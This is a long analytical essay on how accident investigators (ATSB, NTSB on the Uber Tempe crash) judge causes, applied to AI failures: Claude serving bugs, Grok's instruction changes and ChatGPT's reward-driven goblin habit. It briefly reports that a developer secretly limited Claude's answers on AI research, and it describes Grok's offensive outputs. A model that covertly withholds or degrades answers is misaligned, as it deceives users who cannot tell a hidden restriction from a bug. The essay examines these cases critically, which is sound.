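| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% |

The ATSB tells its investigators to treat the boundaries between probability terms as fuzzy, and not to write "unlikely" when they simply lack evidence. It also warns that calling an explanation "the most likely" only ranks it against the others. For example, the most likely of five explanations may have a probability of only 30%.

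Chance causes the same problem for the ATSB's test as for NASA's yes-or-no test. The parents' room was 99.6% likely to be safe even with the line about duplicates in place, so any condition that raised the risk at all would pass the test if it were read literally. The useful question is what would have happened without the condition in the one conversation that went wrong. The line about duplicates passes easily on that question, because the assistant never cancelled the room in re-runs without it. The surname-only list, at 63%, falls just short of the ATSB's threshold for a contributing factor but exceeds the 50% that civil courts use.

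The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) put the sequence of events first and hypotheses about risk factors later. The ATSB says investigators then test whether each proposed factor existed and whether it had an influence, weighing the evidence for and against it. The tests are separate because a condition can be present without making any difference. When a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a runway in Bangkok in 1999, the captain was probably moderately tired, but the ATSB did not find that his tiredness had contributed.

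### Chains of "probably"

The third condition in the ATSB's test lets investigators judge a chain of causes one link at a time. In its example, a shift roster leaves a ship's first mate tired, his tiredness causes a mistake, and the mistake causes the ship to run aground. If each link has a likelihood of 67%, the chance that the roster accounts for the mistake may be as low as 45%, and the chance that it accounts for the grounding falls to 30%. The roster still counts as a contributing factor, although the ATSB accepts that the grounding only "may" not have happened without it.

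The agency accepts such weak connections because the remote factors are often the most useful ones to fix. Improving a roster protects every crew, not only the one whose mate made a mistake. The drawback is that readers misunderstand the finding. After a fatal crash near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, the ATSB listed weaknesses in the aviation regulator's oversight among the contributing factors. The regulator's chief executive did not accept that his agency had caused the pilots' errors, but the ATSB had found only that the design of the oversight made it harder for the regulator to notice problems at the airline. An AI developer that traces a harmful reply to a hurried training schedule would invite the same confusion unless it stated how strong each link was.

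The Queensland coroner who examined the Lockhart River crash praised the ATSB's report but objected to the 66% threshold. He thought it was a mistake to measure judgements about human behaviour so precisely, and that more serious findings should need stronger evidence, as they do in Australian courts. The ATSB replies that its percentages are guides to judgement, not measurements, and that it already takes more care over grave matters such as sabotage. The coroner's first objection is weaker for language models, because investigators can re-run a model to measure some of the probabilities that they would have to estimate in a crash.

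The ATSB also does not let investigators rely only on how often a type of factor is involved in similar accidents. Many experts might have thought that poor crew teamwork contributed to the Lockhart River crash, since it contributes to many others, but the ATSB made no such finding because there was no cockpit voice recording. By that standard, the earlier calculation of a 99% chance that a serving fault caused a chatbot's failure might not be enough until someone checked whether the fault had affected that request. This is a reasonable rule for a report about one event, but a developer deciding whether to repair the fault does not need to wait for the check.

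### What the Uber software did

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

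| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
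| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

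The sensors detected Herzberg in good time and tracked her until the crash. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and could not use them to predict where she was going. It instead assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, and that unknown objects were stationary. A correct label alone might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that pedestrians would cross a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously labelled someone as a pedestrian and measured how they moved.

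Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, less than the car could achieve on that road. When avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software did nothing for one second, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

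Given the changing labels, the rest of the failure follows from the system's design, and this part of the report is close to a certainty explanation. The report explains the labels themselves in much less detail. In one chapter, the NTSB attributes them to the absence of a crosswalk, and in another, it notes that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The NTSB explained in detail the rules that Uber's engineers had written, but not why the system recognised a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Investigators of language models face the harder part of that problem, since most of a model's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

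### What the board named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

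The statement does not mention misclassification, which appears in a separate finding as an example of a limitation that Uber had failed to manage. Press coverage gave it more prominence. Fortune (2019) reported that the design had not allowed for jaywalking pedestrians, and that Uber had told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If Uber was right, the software's failure passes the counterfactual test.

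The NTSB put less emphasis on the system's mistakes because the system was experimental and everyone expected it to make them. The danger of a mistake therefore depended on the safeguards in place to catch it. Uber's training for operators covered jaywalking, so the company knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. Its main safeguard was the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

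Uber had removed other protections. It had recently reduced the operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. If the simulation was realistic, switching the system off was a contributing factor by the ATSB's test.

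Several conditions therefore pass a counterfactual test, so the test cannot determine which one to name as the main cause. The NTSB's choice rests on a judgement about who was responsible for catching the software's errors. That judgement is open to dispute, because the same report describes people as very poor at monitoring automation and calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. A developer could also misuse this reasoning. A company that expects its chatbot to make occasional errors and tells users to check its answers could blame every harmful answer on a user who failed to check. The NTSB avoided the worst of this by holding Uber responsible for the missing protections.

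The operator's distraction is also a low-probability explanation. Video and phone records leave very little doubt that she was distracted just before the crash, but such a lapse almost never ended in a collision. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". Uber's way of testing explains why a crash was likely sooner or later, but an investigator has to add Herzberg's crossing and the operator's glance at her phone to explain why it happened that night.

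### The case against a single root cause

Some critics in safety science think it is a mistake to look for a root cause at all. Richard Cook, a physician, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents need several faults at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone. In his view, calling one of them the root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific, not a technical understanding of the failure. The Tempe crash fits this description, since a second operator, Volvo's automatic braking, or software that kept the tracking history of objects for longer might each have saved Herzberg.

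Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that tracing events backwards has no natural stopping point. Investigators may stop because the evidence runs out, or because they have reached a cause that is familiar, that they know how to fix, or that is politically acceptable to blame. The person closest to the accident often fits several of these descriptions.

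*The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) describes how the method has worked in hospitals, which borrowed it from industries such as aviation. The name encourages staff to look for one cause, or a few, even when many interacting conditions contributed. Investigators often lack time and training, and relationships within the hospital can influence what they report. Many investigations end in weak remedies such as reminders or retraining, and other hospitals seldom hear the lessons.

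Concern about blame can affect how a report states causes, even though American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages arising from an accident. Sarsfield and colleagues report that stakeholders on all sides described the NTSB's findings as a "roadmap to liability". A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to argue about which of several true causes comes first.

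### Choosing what to fix

A report cannot list everything that had to be true for an accident to happen. The ATSB gives the example of a train that leaves ten minutes late because its driver arrived late for work, and later hits a bus at a level crossing. The train would have missed the bus if the driver had been on time, but studying his lateness would not make railways safer. Investigators also have limited time and money. The ATSB has found that some organisations will fix a weakness only once someone shows that it contributed to a real accident.

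The ATSB chooses what to fix by ranking weaknesses according to the risk they pose to future operations, including weaknesses that played no part in the accident. It does not rank contributing factors. The NTSB did something similar in Tempe, despite its headline. Its six recommendations went to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities, and Uber. All six concerned safety management and the oversight of testing. Uber had already changed its software, its braking rules and its supervision of operators.

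This answers much of the criticism. A report can defensibly use "root cause" for the condition that a developer has chosen to remove, if it explains the choice and lists the other conditions that mattered. The hotel can reasonably call the line about duplicates the root cause because deleting it stops the cancellations. Cook's objection applies if the hotel also implies that nothing else contributed.

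### What transfers to AI

AI developers could easily copy the layout of these reports. The NTSB puts facts, analysis and conclusions in separate chapters. The ATSB has a similar structure, and according to its *About investigation reports*, the analysis section shows how the evidence justifies the findings. A reader can then reject a conclusion and still use the facts. For example, anyone who thinks the NTSB should have named the software as the probable cause in Tempe can argue the case from the NTSB's own timeline.

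The NTSB also makes companies parties to its investigations, in which they supply data and expertise while the board reaches the conclusions. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the Tempe investigation. Uber provided the driving data, and NTSB investigators checked it against recordings from Volvo's own equipment where the two overlapped. This arrangement would suit AI incidents, where the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence, but it needs an outside body to lead the investigation, as some proposals for independent AI investigators recognise.

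Preserved records matter at least as much. The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed no activity, and a video service's records showed that her phone had been streaming a programme. For a language model, the equivalent of a flight recorder would include the full input, the exact version of the model and its instructions, the sampling settings, and every action it took through outside tools.

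Other features of accident investigation are harder to apply to AI failures. The NTSB spent 20 months on the Tempe crash, which was feasible only because fatal crashes of experimental cars are rare. A chatbot failure that occurs a few times in 100,000 requests may happen thousands of times a day, so developers have to sample cases and group them. However, they can measure failure rates directly, whereas the NTSB had to rely on 20 simulated walks and a reconstruction of what an attentive driver would have done.

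Crash investigators can also rely on fixed physical laws. The NTSB calculated from the car's speed and the road's grip that the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds, and a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. No comparable law connects a line of instructions to an AI model's reply. A cause that engineers confirm in one version of an AI model may have no effect in the next, and once the developer retires the old version, nobody can repeat the test.

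## Faults found in the serving system: Claude's 2025 bugs and Grok's instruction changes

Some AI failures have a definite cause in the serving system or the system prompt, with no change to the model itself. Two companies published explanations of this kind in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced several weeks of poor replies to three faults in its serving system. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed offensive posts by its chatbot Grok on changes to Grok's instructions.

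### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and did not investigate until late in the month. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the company's early public explanation, which described only one problem. It said that an update to the serving software ("a rollout of our inference stack") had made Claude Opus 4.1's replies worse for 56.5 hours and had also affected Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, gave the full account of three separate faults, the oldest of which dated from 5 August.

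The oldest bug was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle up to a million tokens of text at once, and at first 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were ordinary requests sent to those servers by mistake. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September. Anthropic identifies the routing fault but does not explain why the long-text servers gave worse replies to short requests.

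On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The corrupted output affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. The company gives no figure for the share of requests affected.

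### How the most probable token went missing

The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude normally draws each token only from the most probable candidates, those whose probabilities together reach 99% or 99.9%. The software therefore has to rank the candidates, which is complicated because the model runs on many chips and the probabilities are spread across them. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate ranking method that should have made mistakes only among the least probable tokens. Because of the compiler fault, the method sometimes dropped the most probable token.

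In a hypothetical example, a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97% and a wrong city 1%. If the software loses "Paris", it must draw from the remaining 3%, which raises the wrong city's chance from 1% to one in three.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround "because we believed we'd solved the root cause".

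The mismatch was real, and the engineers had a short program that reproduced it. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate ranking, which now began to affect users. Reproducing a failure shows that a suspected cause can produce it, but an engineer who removes a safeguard is also assuming that nothing else can, which the reproduction does not show.

The ranking fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Users control none of these conditions, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The failures looked random, but a compiled program normally does the same thing under the same conditions, so this account is close to a certainty explanation of the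 missing token. The missing token does not make a bad answer certain, because Claude often recovers from a single mistake later in the reply.

### Why nobody saw a pattern

The faults affected different models on different platforms at different rates. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Some customers therefore saw serious problems while others saw none, and their reports contradicted each other.

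The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per user. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That is compatible with a low rate per request. If 0.8% of all messages were misrouted at random, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The actual errors were clustered, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it, so a user could have a whole conversation on the wrong server.

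Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because they were too noisy. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of the questions on a 500-question test correctly. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and Claude failed every one, its expected score would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.8 points, so the test would almost certainly show nothing unusual.

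Anthropic also did not run its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the misrouting happened. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but deprived the investigators of failing examples.

### How sure Anthropic was of each cause

Anthropic matched its claims about the compiler fault to the evidence for each model. It confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. For Opus 3, it had user reports "compatible with this bug". Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the code as a precaution. That was sensible, since undoing a change that may be harmless requires much less confidence than naming it as the cause.

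"Compatible" indicates weak evidence, because many other faults could also produce complaints about poor replies. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had been less careful on 12 September, when it announced that an issue had "also been identified to impact Opus 3". The more cautious wording five days later is easier to defend.

The routing error is better supported as a cause because of its timing. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day more requests began going to the wrong servers, as we would expect if the misrouting was harmful. Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the complaints to the misrouting.

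Anthropic also denied a rival explanation, stating that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", but outsiders could not verify this. Developers sometimes deliberately change a model's behaviour without telling users. Infobae (2026), in *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic had acknowledged placing hidden limits on some of Claude's answers about language-model research in June 2026, to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival systems. The company withdrew the limits after two days and said it had been wrong not to disclose them. This does not contradict the 2025 denial, which concerned server capacity. But users cannot distinguish a hidden restriction from a bug, so a post-mortem is more convincing if the developer lists the deliberate changes in force at the time.

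### Grok in May 2025: a change with no published wording

xAI's explanation of Grok's remarks about "white genocide" was much shorter. Gizmodo quoted the company as saying that an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions of the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network, took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new instructions told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised further checks and, as IT-Online reported, said it would publish Grok's instructions so that the public could examine every change.

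xAI named a change and a starting time, and asked readers to trust it on everything else. It did not disclose the wording, who had written it or any test of its effect. With the wording, outsiders could have given Grok the same instruction and counted how often it brought up South Africa. An instruction about one political topic also does not by itself explain why Grok raised that topic in answer to unrelated questions.

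The account of the failed safeguard is also incomplete. It explains that the change reached the public because one person bypassed the review, but not why the system allowed this. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Grok had also questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust around the time of the May incident, and xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

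### Grok in July 2025: instructions tested by ablation

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later xAI published a longer explanation, most of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said that an update to the code that prepares Grok's input had accidentally added a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline.

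xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Of eleven added instructions, it blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it deleted the added instructions and then simulated the threads that had led to the offensive replies, to confirm that it had solved the problem.

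This is much better evidence than xAI offered in May, because it published the wording and tested it. But it gave no failure rates, so readers cannot tell whether deleting the three lines reduced offensive replies from 50% to none or from 2% to 1%. They also cannot tell whether each line was harmful alone or only alongside the others. Eleven lines allow 2,048 combinations, and xAI did not say which ones it tried. xAI also said the lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging. That is an interpretation, since an ablation can show that a line changed the replies but not why.

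Other changes to Grok's instructions complicate the explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the weekend of 4 July xAI had openly told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Another new instruction was to assume that media viewpoints were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described users' complaints about a political shift. The Decoder later noted that xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts. xAI also said it had restructured the whole system.

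The offensive posts therefore stopped after several changes, so the timing does not show which change was responsible. The old instructions may have caused the posts only in combination with the new permission. A similar permission appeared soon afterwards in the instructions for Grok 4, which suggests that the permission alone was not enough to cause them, though a different model may respond differently.

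None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and xAI did not explain why Grok reacted to them so strongly. The company said the cause was independent of the language model and reported that its other Grok services were unaffected. That is good evidence that the added instructions triggered the failure. But how a model responds to an instruction depends on its training, which Czopek names as a likely factor, and another model might only have been rude when given the same lines. xAI could have investigated this by giving the lines to older versions of Grok and comparing the results. It also did not explain how the update passed its tests before release.

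### Testing the review that missed a fault

Anthropic tried to answer that last kind of question in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Users had again complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic again found three causes. One was its decision to make the model reason less by default, which it reversed. Another was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour.

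When a user returned to such a session, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, on every later turn, it deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things and repeat itself. The deletion happened automatically once a session met the conditions, but few of the engineers' own sessions did. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from them. One suppressed it in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. That they couldn't reproduce the problem was therefore weak evidence against it, and they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

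Anthropic then tested its automated reviewer by giving it the faulty code again, along with other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This counterfactual test of the review process gives the company a reason to supply its reviewers with more code. However, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, so the result is better evidence about how to prevent a repeat than about what the original reviewers should have noticed. The company also did not report how many times it ran each model, and a model that finds a bug once may miss it the next time.

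The third cause was an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but when engineers removed lines one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published the size of the effect, but it did not publish the margin of error or the number of evaluations. The number matters because running 20 unrelated evaluations at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a false alarm less likely.

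Outside Anthropic, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. InfoQ (2026) reported that the symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's findings, although the post-mortem did not verify all her claims.

### What establishes a located fault

A developer can justify calling an explanation certain by finding a specific change, showing that the failures started and ended when it did, reproducing the failure under the stated conditions, and showing that the failure stops after the fix. The table compares four of the faults on these points.

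| Fault | Located change | Dates | Reproduction | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's missing token (Haiku 3.5) | New sampling code | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 | Yes, in a small test program | No ongoing problems seen by 12 September |
| Grok, May 2025 | Instruction, wording unpublished | Start given as 14 May, 3:15 a.m. | None reported | Change reversed; no test reported |
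| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions, published | 16 hours from 7 July, 11 p.m. | Ablations, without rates | Simulated threads passed; other changes made too |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Faulty deletion code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Cause confirmed after early difficulty | Anthropic reports it resolved |

A change found during an investigation may be harmless. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers investigated complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. They reviewed more than 100 code changes and found that one part of the system had been adding two extra line breaks to the model's input. After testing, they concluded that the line breaks did not affect performance. Without that test, they could have published a precise but wrong explanation.

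Matching dates can support more than one cause. Anthropic introduced the output corruption bug and the compiler fault within about a day of each other, both on its TPU servers, so timing alone could not separate them. Its post-mortem gives two dates for the sampling change, 25 and 26 August. The symptoms were more helpful, but they can also mislead. Codex sometimes switched to Korean in the middle of an English answer, much as Claude had produced Thai. Tibo's team traced this to a bug in code that restricts which tokens the model can choose, and estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

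If a developer describes the faulty component but gives none of the other evidence, readers can check very little. In February 2024 ChatGPT began producing nonsense, and OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed this to an optimisation that made the software choose slightly wrong numbers for tokens on certain configurations of graphics chips. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic's compiler fault later showed how such an error can happen. But OpenAI's short notice gives no failure rate and no test that reproduced the problem, only a statement that a fix had resolved it.

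A failure can also return for a different reason after a successful fix. In mid-July 2025, Grok 4 began calling itself "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about the earlier incident.

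## A habit traced to training: ChatGPT's goblins and its flattery

Anthropic and xAI could date most of their faults to the day or hour and undo them without changing the model. A habit learned in training is harder to trace. It appears as a gradual change in how often the model does something, and the most direct way to test a suspected cause is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. OpenAI has published accounts of two such habits in ChatGPT: mentioning goblins and flattering users.

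### The goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Goblin metaphors are usually harmless, and OpenAI was not alarmed, but it would have to investigate a dangerous habit in much the same way.

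Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

From those two figures we can calculate a rate ratio, which compares the number of mentions per reply inside and outside the personality:

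(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. Fantasy games are also unlikely to explain much of the gap, although people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about them more. For the topic alone to produce the gap, conversations where goblins were likely to come up would have to be at least 78 times as common among Nerdy users as among everyone else.

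The same figures give an attributable share, the proportion of cases that would disappear without the suspected factor. If Nerdy replies had mentioned goblins only as often as other replies did, total mentions would have been about 66% lower. OpenAI could have checked this prediction after it withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions to the withdrawal but does not state the size of the drop in its text.

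Readers cannot work out from a ratio how probable a goblin was. If ChatGPT mentioned goblins once in every 10,000 replies overall, there would have been one mention for about every 375 Nerdy replies and one for every 29,000 others. If it mentioned them a hundred times as often, the ratio would be the same. The blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, by andreea, lists absolute rates among the things missing from OpenAI's account. Without those rates, readers cannot tell whether Nerdy made a goblin probable or only raised a low probability, though the second is very likely.

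The ratio also does not separate the effect of the personality's instructions from the effect of its training. A model told to be playful and nerdy might mention goblins often even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. OpenAI accepts that the prompt "partially explained the quirkiness". It could have measured the prompt's effect by giving the same prompt to a model from before the Nerdy training, but it reports no such comparison.

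### A reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI next looked for a cause in the reinforcement learning, during which the model writes several replies to each task. Its researchers, with help from Codex, compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for replies containing either word. Because the replies answered the same task, a difference in topic cannot explain the difference in scores.

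OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that could give 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent and the reward did not actually favour creatures, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time, and even less often with more datasets. The effect therefore seems real, but OpenAI does not report its size, and a tiny advantage in most datasets would give the same 76.2%.

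The reward may also have favoured playful replies in general, and those replies may have happened to contain more goblins. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical replies and scoring them again. In either case training would have made goblins more common, so the reward remains a plausible cause. The difference matters for the repair because, if the reward favoured playfulness, removing goblins from the training data might only lead to another tic, as andreea suggests. OpenAI did find that the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

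### The goblins outside the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in replies without it. Some of those replies were presumably ordinary answers to questions about goblins. To explain the rest, OpenAI has to claim that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Its main evidence is that, as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would anything else in the training that made goblins more common everywhere.

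The finding also makes the 78 to 1 ratio harder to explain. If mentions tripled both inside and outside the personality, the ratio would not have changed. So if OpenAI's figures describe the same model, the training OpenAI tracked can explain why goblins became more common but not why they were so concentrated in Nerdy replies. That concentration must have come from earlier training or from the prompt.

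OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to spread. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded replies contain goblins, and the model produces more such replies. Developers then use some of the model's own replies as examples for fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found "many" examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", so the model had such material to learn from. But OpenAI does not say what share of the data these examples made up, whether that share was unusual, or how many of them came from Nerdy training.

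OpenAI is more cautious about the wider spread. It calls the link to the Nerdy personality "the first connection to the root cause", but writes that "the evidence suggests" transfer in the wider case. This wording fairly reflects the difference in strength between the two claims. Elsewhere in the post OpenAI is less careful, saying "From there, the goblins spread" and again that it found "the root cause".

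Press coverage was less cautious. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* called the Nerdy training "the culprit" and reported that the personality "drove" 66.7% of mentions. OpenAI had reported only that 66.7% of mentions occurred in responses with that personality.

### The missing retraining test

OpenAI reports no experiment comparing models trained with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have directly tested whether the reward caused the habit. Repeating the full training of a large commercial model to explain one word would be hard to justify, but a shorter run on a smaller model would have taken less compute and still been informative.

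The repairs do not establish what caused the habit. In training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. If a later model stopped mentioning goblins, nobody could tell which change had worked. Filtering would probably reduce the mentions whatever had caused them.

The simplest version of the story does not fit GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality yet mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Transfer could explain this, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the cause and learned from data that contained goblins. A separate, undiscovered cause would explain it about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. OpenAI's immediate remedy in Codex was to instruct the model never to talk about such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously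 relevant", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Such an instruction can suppress a habit from any source, so its success would not help identify the cause.

OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin rates for any later model, and the best additional evidence comes from outside the company. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case by fine-tuning small open models on replies that mentioned goblins, always under one system prompt, and then counting goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread, and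 one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

Earlier training also mattered. Models fine-tuned only under specialised prompts mentioned goblins in 0.4% of replies under other prompts. Models that had already learned the habit without a system prompt mentioned goblins in 46.4% of such replies, and the same specialised training raised that figure to 68.0%.

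Transfer is therefore possible but not automatic. The results fit the later part of OpenAI's account better than the beginning. Rewarding mentions of goblins in one personality could easily strengthen a habit the model already had in general use, but the results do not explain how the habit first became general.

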